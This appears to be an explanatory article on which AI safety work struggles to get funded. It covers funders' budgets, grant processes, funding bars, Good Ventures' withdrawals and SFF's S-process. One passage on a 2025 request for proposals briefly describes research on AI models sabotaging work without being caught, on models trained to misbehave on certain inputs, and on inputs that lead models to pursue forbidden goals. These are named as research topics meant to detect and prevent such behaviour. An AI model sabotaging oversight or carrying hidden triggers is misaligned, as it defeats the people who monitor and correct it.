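# Which AI safety work struggles to get funded, and why

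## Who funds AI safety, and what counts as neglect

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. AI companies fund part of it through their own safety teams, and governments fund another part. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, runs a £27 million research grant programme with partners from industry and philanthropy. Researchers and organizations outside the companies depend heavily on philanthropy, most of which passes through a few funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures.

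AI safety received little funding until recently. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2023 at about $46 million. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. These figures use different definitions of the field, so the growth rate is uncertain, but funding has clearly increased. A project that went unfunded in 2020 therefore faced very different conditions from one that goes unfunded in 2026.

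### The main funders

Manifund, a website where people publicly post funding proposals, keeps a running digest of the field's grantmakers. The figures below come from the November 1 edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Open applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
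| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | 232 | $1B | Mostly calls on set topics |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60M | – | $200M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations | $30M | – | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | – | – | $100M | No |
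| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn; in 2026 also Moskovitz | $35M | 88 | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | 0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | – | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $20M | Occasional calls, none open |
| BlueDot Impact | Includes a $25.6M grant from Coefficient Giving | $0 | 0 | $11M | Yes |
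| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | – | – | about $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | $6M | 144 | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund, until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Donations, with a first grant from LTFF's remaining money | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | Yes |

Many of these numbers are estimates. Manifund extrapolated from ten months of giving to a full year for BlueDot and itself. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had instead doubled the half-year rise in a total on Longview's website, which gives roughly $350 million. SFF had announced $20–40 million for 2026, but its main round alone came to $63 million.

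Even for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, figures for 2025 giving differ depending on what they include. The $409 million is the sum of two of its funds in a public database that lacks some large grants. Its own figure of $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million for technical safety alone.

Some money also appears in the table twice. BlueDot can regrant money from Coefficient Giving as hundreds of small grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund expects this to change the overall picture little. Two rows can also share a donor, which matters more for the question of neglect. Moskovitz is paying $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and he tentatively offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone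 Commons. Different people choose the grants in those rounds, so a project that Coefficient Giving's staff turned down can be considered again, but some of the money comes from the same donor.

With those cautions, the 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, and Coefficient Giving provides 72 percent of it. The total for 2026 is expected to be about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to 54 percent, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation and several smaller funders have grown. Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff after the company's share listing could change the funders' shares again. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* discusses these potential gifts.

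The six funders that take general applications (see the last column) expect to give a combined $142 million or so in 2026, under 8 percent of the total. Coefficient Giving widens access somewhat through calls for proposals on specific topics, and one of its teams accepts general applications for work that fits no call. Most of the rest of the money goes to people a funder has sought out.

### How a grant comes about

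Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. A staff member, the grant investigator, identifies a person or organization, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree the idea merits attention, the investigator examines what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then argues for the grant in a longer document, and senior staff decide, often within two weeks. Next, staff recommend the grant to the body that holds the money, such as Good Ventures, which does legal checks and pays. After payment, there are occasional progress calls and, for some grants, an investigation for renewal. Applicants who answer an open call may skip the first stages.

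Coefficient Giving has become faster at approving grants. It reported in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

More than 99.5 percent of the grants that staff conditionally approve end in payment, but that figure counts only the proposals that reach the donor, so it understates the donor's influence. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue. Staff who know a donor's limits have little reason to spend months on a grant that falls outside them, so the donor's preferences probably have most of their effect before any formal vote. Open Philanthropy once made this explicit by requiring that at least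 90 percent of a program officer's grantmaking consist of grants that co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Officers could spend up to 10 percent at their own discretion, subject to basic checks.

Anyone may apply to SFF. Applications first go to about 40 people called Speculators, each of whom can make quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A grant from a Speculator guarantees a place in the main round, and over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. In the main round, several part-time recommenders rank the applications independently, and the donors then decide what to pay. One enthusiastic Speculator is therefore enough to get an unusual project in front of the recommenders, whereas at Coefficient Giving the project first needs an investigator who wants to spend time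 on it.

### The funding bar and the marginal grant

A funder has to compare good proposals when they cost more than its budget. Suppose it has $10 million and four proposals, and its staff score the good each would do in a common unit. Project A costs $3 million and should produce 90 units, or 30 per million dollars. Project B costs $4 million and should produce 80, or 20 per million. Project C costs $3 million and should produce 36, or 12 per million. Project D costs $2 million and should produce 20, or 10 per million. The funder pays for A, B and C, which uses its whole budget.

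The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will still make a grant, here 12 units per million dollars. C is the marginal grant, the last one the funder makes. People also use "marginal grant" for D, the first one the funder would make with more money. D gets nothing, although the funder expects it to do good. With a budget of $12 million, the funder would fund D and the bar would fall to 10, even though D had not changed.

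The same arithmetic applies to a second donor. If a newcomer pays for A, the first funder has $3 million left over for D and whatever comes after it, so the newcomer has in effect paid for those weaker projects. If the newcomer instead finds a project E that is also worth 30 units per million but that the first funder can't support for some reason, each dollar achieves two and a half times as much as it would in C. Coefficient Giving makes this kind of claim when it tells outside donors that it can typically point them to opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

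Actual grantmakers rarely have such tidy scores. According to *Grantmaking approach* by EA Funds, which runs LTFF, grantmakers reason in terms of expected value but may not calculate it for every grant. The funding bar is then mostly a shared sense of how good the last few grants were, and two careful people can disagree about whether a project clears it.

The example also assumes that all four proposals already exist, but the best one may not have been written yet. Coefficient Giving describes many of its best grants as far above its funding bar, yet impossible to make until its staff had recruited a founder or, in effect, built the organization. In this approach, called active grantmaking, the funder defines a missing project and looks for someone to run it. Coefficient Giving concedes in the same letter that this takes far more staff time per dollar at the start than raising the budgets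 of existing grantees.

### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People who call some kind of AI safety work neglected may mean that it receives little money, less than it could use well, or less than it deserves. The 2025 appeal for more funders makes all three claims about AI safety. It says that climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large, that known projects could put more money to good use, and that the field is underfunded relative to the scale of the risk.

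The funding total for an area of work depends on how that area is defined. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* deliberately excludes spending on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labor market, so its totals leave out work on these present harms. Trace, a database with $3.5 billion of grants, covers a wider range of work, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of its subject labels and that some may be wrong. A low total may also reflect work that needs little money. Six people working on a mathematical problem, for example, may already have all they can spend.

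The second claim concerns room for more funding, meaning how much more money an organization could put to good use on top of what it has raised. Grant totals don't measure this, because a large grantee can have plenty of room and a tiny one none. In a discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, one commenter named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them, most within the past year. Both may well be right, because an organization that is already well funded can still have good uses for more money.

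Whether an organization has room for more funding also depends on what counts as using money "well". The grantmaker replied that an organization may be able to use more money effectively and still fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. Its supporters will then say that it has room for more funding, and the funder will say that it has none at the current bar, even though they may agree on every fact about the organization. Showing a shortfall that the funder would also recognize requires evidence that projects above the bar went without money.

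How much funding work deserves depends on how much the problem matters and whether the approach could solve it. If AI systems can suffer, research on their welfare may deserve far more than it gets, but grant databases can't show whether they suffer. Work can also get less than it deserves even when more money would do little to advance it. A subject may deserve $50 million a year but have only three competent people willing to work on it. A larger budget would then do little until somebody trained or recruited more.

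### Seven reasons why a project goes unfunded

A gap in the grant records has many possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy. Seven recur in the funders' own accounts.

1. The funder judged the project too weak, in absolute terms or against its rivals. Coefficient Giving expects to keep declining many proposals, "even good ones", in favor of its most important bets.
2. The project conflicts with the donor's own preferences or reputation. SFF withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026 because of the recipient's public statements.
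3. The law stands in the way. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* warns that international laws and restrictions prevent grants in some jurisdictions.
4. The grantee cannot accept that donor's money, or cannot accept more of it. A group that works on European policy may need funders whom politicians recognize as European.
5. Nobody had time to evaluate the project. Some organizations wait in Coefficient Giving's queue for renewal or expansion with no staff free to investigate them soon.
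6. Nobody applied. The same grantmaker wanted to see a credible scorecard of AI companies and counted it among dozens of projects that someone still had to start; in September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) began a public search for founders.
7. The funder did not know the applicant. In 2024 Open Philanthropy expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals and said that it might not answer inquiries.

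The first reason is deliberate deprioritization, meaning the funder considered the work and ranked it below its bar. The last three are structural neglect, meaning a project goes unfunded because of how funding is organized, whatever its merit. The middle three are harder to classify because Good Ventures may have considered a field carefully before deciding to stay out of it, while the individual projects in that field still go unexamined. These three reasons are also specific to one donor. In a field with ten funders of similar size, a group that could not take one donor's money would ask another, but where one donor supplies more than half the funding, the same obstacle can cut the group off from most of the available money.

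Applicants can seldom tell why they were not funded. An application still awaiting review looks the same to the applicant as one that has been quietly rejected, and a funder that dislikes a project has little incentive to say so. Several causes may also operate at once. For example, an unknown researcher with an unfashionable idea may never apply because they have heard that nobody funds such work, which leaves no record of an application or a refusal.

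## What the largest funder says it will not fund

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and that, by default, it would take up no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Elsewhere it generally planned to keep increasing its giving. Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision itself, rather than leaving it with Open Philanthropy's staff, and wrote that it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It was cutting back because each new cause took a lot of its leaders' time and rapid expansion had stretched them too thin. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, so the leaders who were stretched too thin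 were presumably Tuna and Moskovitz themselves.

Five percent of such a large budget can be most of a small field's income. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities says that grants on farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months. Good Ventures stopped funding both areas. Rethink Priorities also attributes a significant loss of funding for digital sentience research to the change, but calls that estimate speculative.

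Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), posted on a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. He gave one example of work the decision ruled out. His staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could matter morally for their own sake, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

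Berger also expected staff to apply a higher bar to any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention, so a controversial project could become harder to fund even in an area that Good Ventures had kept. He called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. More donors would make the field's income steadier and reduce the time and energy Good Ventures spent on being the dominant funder.

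Neither announcement listed the sub-causes. When a reader asked for the list, another named the ones he knew of: wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, digital minds and gene editing. Anyone planning a project near the edge of these areas had to rely on such second-hand knowledge.

### Was it about reputation?

In the same thread, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, gave a less flattering explanation. He guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz mainly objected to work that could hurt their public reputation or seemed "weird". LessWrong is the main meeting place of the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in better reasoning, many of whom worried about AI long before it was a common concern. Habryka had a stake in this, because Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong.

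In his first reply, part of which he later withdrew because he felt readers had misunderstood it, Moskovitz said that some work harmed the whole movement's reputation and not only him and his wife. Research on digital minds, for instance, could lead people to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious. He added that he was not arguing against the research itself, and hoped that another funder would pay for it and take on the work of explaining it.

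However, he considered "PR risk" too narrow a description, and said his energy, tolerance for stress and political influence were more limited than his money. For example, his political giving made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it enough to accept that. Insect welfare cost little money, but he was not convinced that it deserved attention ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and small areas like it kept adding up. The cuts were to areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. He had first tried to make finer distinctions between grants, but he could not predict which ones he would regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the choice to its staff.

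Moskovitz also objected to the rationality community's norms. In comments listed under his name, he wrote that rationalists actively made room for views he did not want to support, even at other people's events, and that he could at least control whether he contributed to this. Habryka was therefore partly right that reputation mattered, but so did disagreement with the recipients and fatigue, and Moskovitz does not clearly separate the three. None of these reasons depends on how much good a particular project would have done.

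### What the grantmaking staff replied

In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, wrote that the team declined most of the opportunities it came across, and that outsiders could not infer the reason from a refusal (lukeprog, 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He said most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often the staff thought a project was good but considered themselves the wrong people to fund it, or had other priorities that quarter.

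He also said that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. Over the past year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from such donors, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. These donors turned down most of its recommendations, but he said that in aggregate the advice often led to funding for the recommended groups.

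In an item about US politics, Muehlhauser called AI policy work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, and wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to "several funders". A reader named Jason asked whether it was significant that the item did not mention Good Ventures. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He did not specify which kinds, but said the restriction was much narrower than the rumored refusal to fund anything even slightly right of center. The post was meant to clear up misconceptions, but readers could easily have missed this restriction if Jason had not asked.

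Muehlhauser did not think the restriction should change anyone's plans much, because other donors had millions of dollars for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found only a few projects above its bar after years of searching. Habryka disagreed. He thought the staff rarely met the people who could do this work well, and that losing the largest donor gave founders a strong reason to avoid it. Both descriptions may be accurate. If potential founders believe that nobody will fund conservative AI policy work, few will start organizations, and a grantmaker with money for them will find too few to support.

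The two men also disagreed about how much other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka defended his figure using the example of a four-year pooled fund that received about $20 million a year from other donors. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million a year. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year, so it would take roughly three such funds to push its share below 95 percent.

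Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* later reported that about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024 came from funders other than Good Ventures. That is three times Habryka's figure, but it measures something different. It counts in full money that some donors might have given anyway, and it may count all of a $104 million, four-year fund against lead poisoning as money raised in 2024. It also covers every cause, so it doesn't show how much non-Good Ventures money was available for AI policy. By either figure, a group that Good Ventures would not fund had lost access to by far the largest donor on Open Philanthropy's list.

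### Todd's list and his two estimates

The fullest public list of affected work comes from Benjamin Todd rather than Good Ventures, and the categories are his own. He published it in December 2024 in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, based on what he had seen as a recommender in SFF's latest grant round.

| Kind of work | Good Ventures' position, according to Todd | Reason he gave |
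|---|---|---|
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks | Recently stopped | None |
| Digital sentience, regulation of explosive economic growth | Recently stopped | None |
| The rationality community, including LessWrong and Lightcone | Recently stopped | None |
| High school outreach | Recently stopped | None |
| Many think tanks outside the US | Not funding, or not fully | They don't want to appear influenced by an American organization |
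| Technical safety nonprofits | Funding, but probably too little | Difficulty hiring grantmakers |
| Political campaigns | Not funding | Foundations can't contribute to them |
| Most agent foundations work | Not funding | Below the funding bar |
| Nuclear security | Not funding | Less cost-effective on average than work on AI |

Only the first four rows describe withdrawals. In the rest, the obstacle is the law, the grantee's own wishes, or a judgment about value. For example, Todd says Open Philanthropy's staff considered most work on agent foundations (mathematical and conceptual research on goals and reasoning in idealized agents) and ranked it too low to fund. He adds that they might have been mistaken about some of it.

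He then estimated that many organizations in these categories had recently had access to only about 25 percent of the available philanthropic capital, and that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. If the ordinary bar is 12 units of good per million dollars, as in the example with projects A to D, an excluded group would have needed to promise between 18 and 36 units. A project worth 20 would have passed easily with access to Good Ventures, but without it would have been funded only if the bar was near the bottom of Todd's range.

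Both figures are one recommender's guesses, and he published no calculation for either. The first is plausible, since funders other than Coefficient Giving account for 28 percent of Manifund's total for 2025 (and an expected 46 percent for 2026). The second is harder to check because it depends on how Todd scored the proposals he reviewed and how he thought Good Ventures would have scored them. He expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, so neither figure reliably describes 2026.

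### Work the funder wanted but did not fund fast enough

Todd's table includes technical safety, even though Open Philanthropy never said it wanted to leave the area. The organization later agreed with him. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy reported committing roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research that year, a pace Berger judged too slow. He said this was because the organization had struggled to hire senior people, failing to find an outside expert to lead the work, and because disappointing returns on earlier grants had made it cautious. It then took too long to notice that better AI models were making this research more productive. Work on protecting AI models from theft also suffered, because for several years nobody on the staff was clearly responsible for it.

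This admission is strong evidence because it reflects badly on the organization that made it. It also shows how caution after poor results, which is a judgment about the work, can combine with a vacant post, which delays proposals regardless of their quality.

Open Philanthropy tried to catch up in 2025 with a request for proposals that offered at least $40 million over a few months. The accompanying guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) describes 21 research areas, some of them marked with a star or a dagger. Stars mark the areas Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund. Daggers mark those for which it would set a high bar, and it advises applicants with a choice of topics to avoid them.

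The starred areas include control evaluations, in which one team of researchers builds a system for getting useful work out of a possibly untrustworthy AI model, and another team plays a model trying to sabotage the work without being caught. Another starred area is training models to misbehave on certain inputs, to see whether safety methods can detect or remove the fault. Open Philanthropy also starred the search for inputs that make models competently pursue forbidden goals, and new ways of preventing such behavior in the worst cases. All four areas involve experiments on current language models.

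Open Philanthropy ruled out some proposals even on starred topics. Applicants who wanted to search for harmful inputs had to study cases in which a model competently pursues a bad goal. Projects on models that hallucinate or misunderstand requests did not qualify, because Open Philanthropy expected ordinary progress in AI to fix those errors. Robust unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous facts, had no star, and the facts had to stay forgotten even when an attacker had full access to the model's parameters.

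A dagger is much milder than an exclusion because a strong enough proposal could still be funded. But it may reduce the number of proposals. A researcher who could work on either of two topics has good reason to choose the starred one, and a student choosing a specialty may do the same. If few dagger projects get grants, the grant list alone can't show whether reviewers rejected the proposals or researchers never wrote them.

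### The claim that other donors can do 2 to 5 times better

In its October 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving claimed that outside donors can find grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. It attributed the figure to several factors together, so the figure reflects not only how good the excluded work is.

Some of the opportunities fall outside Good Ventures' scope, and the essay gives certain conservative policy groups as an example. Others are at organizations that Good Ventures already supports. Many of the strongest grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so they may have to refuse a larger grant from Good Ventures until they find another donor. The essay describes this as an implicit match, in which each outside dollar lets the organization accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

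The value of the match depends on what Good Ventures would otherwise have done with its dollar. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 at Good Ventures' margin and *v* at the organization. An outside dollar is worth *v* directly, and the match adds *v* − 1 by moving a Good Ventures dollar from its marginal use to the organization, for a total of 2*v* − 1. If the organization is no better than the marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the match adds nothing. If *v* is 1.5, the outside dollar achieves 2, and if *v* is 3, it achieves 5.

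An organization that Good Ventures gladly supports could therefore account for the whole range from 2 to 5. Coefficient Giving published no breakdown, so the claim can't show that conservative groups, or any other excluded category, are 2 to 5 times better than what Good Ventures funds. The figure also describes opportunities that staff picked for donors, in an essay meant to attract those donors, and the average excluded project is probably worse. Still, Coefficient Giving, which knows Good Ventures' portfolio best, is admitting that it believes some of the best available grants are ones Good Ventures will not or cannot make alone.

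### Changes of position, and refusals nobody announces

Some of the 2024 exclusions did not last. According to an October 1, 2025 update in Berger's thread, Good Ventures had become open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants and some research on humanity's long-term future, case by case for the time being. Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a huge change in practice, because it was already directing more money from other donors. The change removed the most obvious obstacle for people in these fields, but came with no promise of a particular amount.

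By 2026 Moskovitz was also a listed funder of SFF's main round and of Lightcone Commons, where other people choose the grants. This fits what he had told Habryka two years earlier, that he wanted a more diverse group of funders to share the responsibility of choosing and defending grants. It does not mean that Good Ventures would now make the same grants directly.

Public statements are most useful when they name a field and a date, as Berger did for digital minds, and much less useful for exclusions that staff handle quietly. Habryka suspected that Open Philanthropy's own estimates became less reliable on topics where Good Ventures had strong opinions related to reputation, because staff had to avoid repeated conflict with their main donor. He also thought an applicant could lose a grant by publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz. Muehlhauser had written that his team funded hundreds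 of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, but that describes the staff's tolerance, not how the donor would react.

The grant records do little to resolve such suspicions. Open Philanthropy said in its 2024 review that its public database generally omitted grants it had advised other donors to make. A group missing from the database might have been turned down, might have received money from another donor on Open Philanthropy's advice, or might never have applied.

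Jason, whose question had made the right-of-center restriction public, argued that a funder as large as Good Ventures should be open about the niches it won't support, because other people base their plans on what it funds. Someone who cares about such a niche might decide to earn money and fund it instead of working in it, and someone about to take a job there needs to know that the largest donor will not pay for it. He did not criticize Good Ventures for having the restriction.

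## What application records and published margins show

After its 2024 and 2025 grant rounds, SFF published lists of organizations that would have received more money from a larger budget. These lists are much better evidence of a funder's bar than general statements like those from Good Ventures. But they are easy to misread without knowing how SFF divides its money.

### How the S-process works

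The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) describes its method as the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender states how much good the next dollar would do for each application, and how that value falls as the project receives more. A program then lets the recommenders take turns giving some money to the project they think would do the most good with it. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers until the last meeting. Meanwhile, the donor states how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct another dollar, and can adjust the final amounts.

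Suppose a donor has $400,000 and equally trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, who are considering projects X, Y and Z. Each turn distributes $100,000. The table shows how much each recommender values a project's first, second and third $100,000.

| Project | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 5, 1 |
| Y | 8, 5, 1 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 2 |

Ana first gives $100,000 to X, and Ben gives $100,000 to Z. On her second turn, Ana gives $100,000 to Y, because she values that at 8 and a second payment to X at 6. Ben gives another $100,000 to Z. X and Y end up with $100,000 each and Z with $200,000, even though Ana thinks Z is worthless. If the program had averaged their numbers, X and Y would have received $200,000 each and Z nothing.

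The result also depends on whom the donor trusts. If Ana directs $300,000 and Ben only $100,000, Z gets $100,000 and X gets $200,000.

Suppose the donor again trusts them equally and adds $200,000. Ana gives her share to X and Ben gives his to Y, so a list of projects that would benefit from a larger budget contains only those that already have grants. SFF produces its lists in much the same way, by rerunning the simulation with more money.

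### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, above the $10–20 million SFF had expected. Twelve recommenders took part, six in the Main Track and three each in the tracks concerned with freedom and fairness. Half of the 88 grants were below about $240,000, and the eight grants above $1 million made up a third of the money.

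SFF also included an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's numbers, which accounted for only $3.58 million. Excluding it, 33 of the 88 grants had support from recommenders in just one track. SFF recommended $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, and $1.56 million of that came from the three people on the Freedom Track. An unpopular project can therefore do well at SFF if a recommender the donor trusts likes it enough.

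But this also makes the results depend heavily on who the recommenders are. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, although SFF had expected $2–4 million. The three Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. Recommenders could support any application, so these totals don't show how much work on freedom or fairness received. Applications flagged only for fairness received $3.6 million, compared with $1.11 million for those flagged only for freedom.

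About $9.7 million of the total, or 28 percent, depended on recipients raising money from other donors. Each organization chose how much SFF's donor, Jaan Tallinn, would add for every outside dollar. MIRI chose one dollar, so it had to raise $1.39 million to claim the same amount. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents and had to raise about $2.8 million to claim $696,000. SFF's algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such terms. Matching helps organizations that can attract other donors, but a group with no other donors can't collect the match.

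### Who would have received the next dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $19.86 million in 2024. It also simulated adding another $5 million and another $10 million. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists only the resulting additions of at least $100,000 or at least 10 percent of the applicant's request.

The list has 54 entries, and 25 of them would have received money from the first extra $5 million. The largest additions would have gone to well-known organizations: $320,000 to the Center for AI Safety, $280,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $250,000 to Palisade Research and $220,000 to the research training program MATS. Some smaller groups would have received extra money only if the budget had grown by $10 million. The Center for AI Policy would then have received $90,000, the Midas Project $40,000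 and the Sentience Institute $30,000. At least one recommender thought these smaller groups deserved more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the grants that an additional $5 million or $15 million would fund. Of its 55 entries, 51 would give more money to charities that the round had already supported. In the larger scenario, those 51 entries account for about 90 percent of the $14.2 million listed. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would have received another $1.21 million, and the biosecurity group SecureBio another $950,000.

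The true share of top-ups may be lower, because some of these charities are fiscal sponsors, which receive money on behalf of several projects. Money listed under a charity SFF has funded before could therefore be for a new project. Even so, the list mainly shows that organizations SFF already supports have room for more funding. It provides little evidence that many excellent newcomers fall just below the bar.

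It also doesn't rule out such newcomers. A project will never appear on the list, however large the simulated budget, if every recommender considers it worthless or nobody examined it. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, is not named among the 2025 grants, but its absence alone doesn't show why.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) budget is also flexible. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that most rounds from 2020 to 2024 ended above the amount announced beforehand. For the 2026 main round, SFF had planned $14–28 million across the three tracks, but the final recommendations, which Moskovitz is helping to pay for, came to more than twice that. The donors apparently give more when they like the proposals they see. If so, an organization just below the final bar missed out partly because the donors judged the next grants not worth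 making, not only because the money had run out.

### What acceptance rates can and can't show

Some funders publish how many applications they received. The following figures include two ordinary science funders for comparison.

| Program | Applications | Awards | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| UK Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% |
| European Research Council, Synergy Grants | 957 | 48 | 5.0% |
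| Austrian Science Fund, second board meeting of 2026 | 407 | 108 | 26.5% |

The European figures come from The Brussels Times' *€500m in EU research grants targets big questions with global collaboration*, and the Austrian figures come from the funder itself, FWF (2026). Synergy Grants, which pay for teams of two to four researchers, have a lower acceptance rate than ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander. A low acceptance rate is therefore not unusual and does not by itself show that AI safety lacks money. The rate also depends on how easy it is to apply, because a short form attracts more casual applications than one that takes weeks to complete.

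ACX Grants isn't an AI safety program either. The 2025 grants included money for more nutritious corn, asteroid detection and organ donation. They also included $65,000 for an Australian AI policy group and $15,000 for research on whether language models can report how they make decisions.

Scott Alexander (2025) wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that many of the 612 unsuccessful applicants had great ideas but missed out because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, because of conflicts of interest, or because there wasn't enough money. Others had good ideas that didn't fit his approach, and a few seemed to be suffering from delusions encouraged by chatbots. He didn't say how many applicants were in each group, so we can't tell how many good projects were rejected for lack of money and how many projects a richer fund would also have declined.

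The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives a figure of over 95 percent for Speculation Grants, the quick grants that its Speculators make before the main round. The figure covers only the applications that recommenders evaluated, so it is not an acceptance rate and can't be used to calculate how many applicants the Speculators turned away. Recommenders can add an application themselves, though SFF says this is rare.

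A Speculator can grant an organization more than the recommenders support. In 2025, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had a Speculation Grant of $235,000, but the later evaluation supported only $85,000. Under SFF's rules, the institute keeps the larger amount. Such differences totaled $590,000 across the round.

### Too many applications to read

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has been an SFF recommender four times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. Many of the strong applicants were growing beyond what SFF could support. He also says that he could not seriously investigate all the promising ones, even after working well beyond the required hours, and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

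By 2026, over 200 applications remained after the initial filter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says that the process was "clearly breaking down". Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, which would give them nine minutes per application if they did nothing else. He has sometimes spent several times as many hours and still felt short of time, partly because the procedures required him to interact with every application more than once.

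This is good evidence that some applications fail without a proper evaluation. Mowshowitz has seen the applications, and he is criticizing a process he took part in and still supports on the whole. His belief that much more money could be well spent is harder to assess. In the same post he wrote that he would have been happy to see his choices receive "vastly more money" than the round would have available, but that was before SFF's main round outgrew its planned budget, so at least part of the shortage he saw may have disappeared.

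### LTFF's decline and the launch of Lightcone Commons

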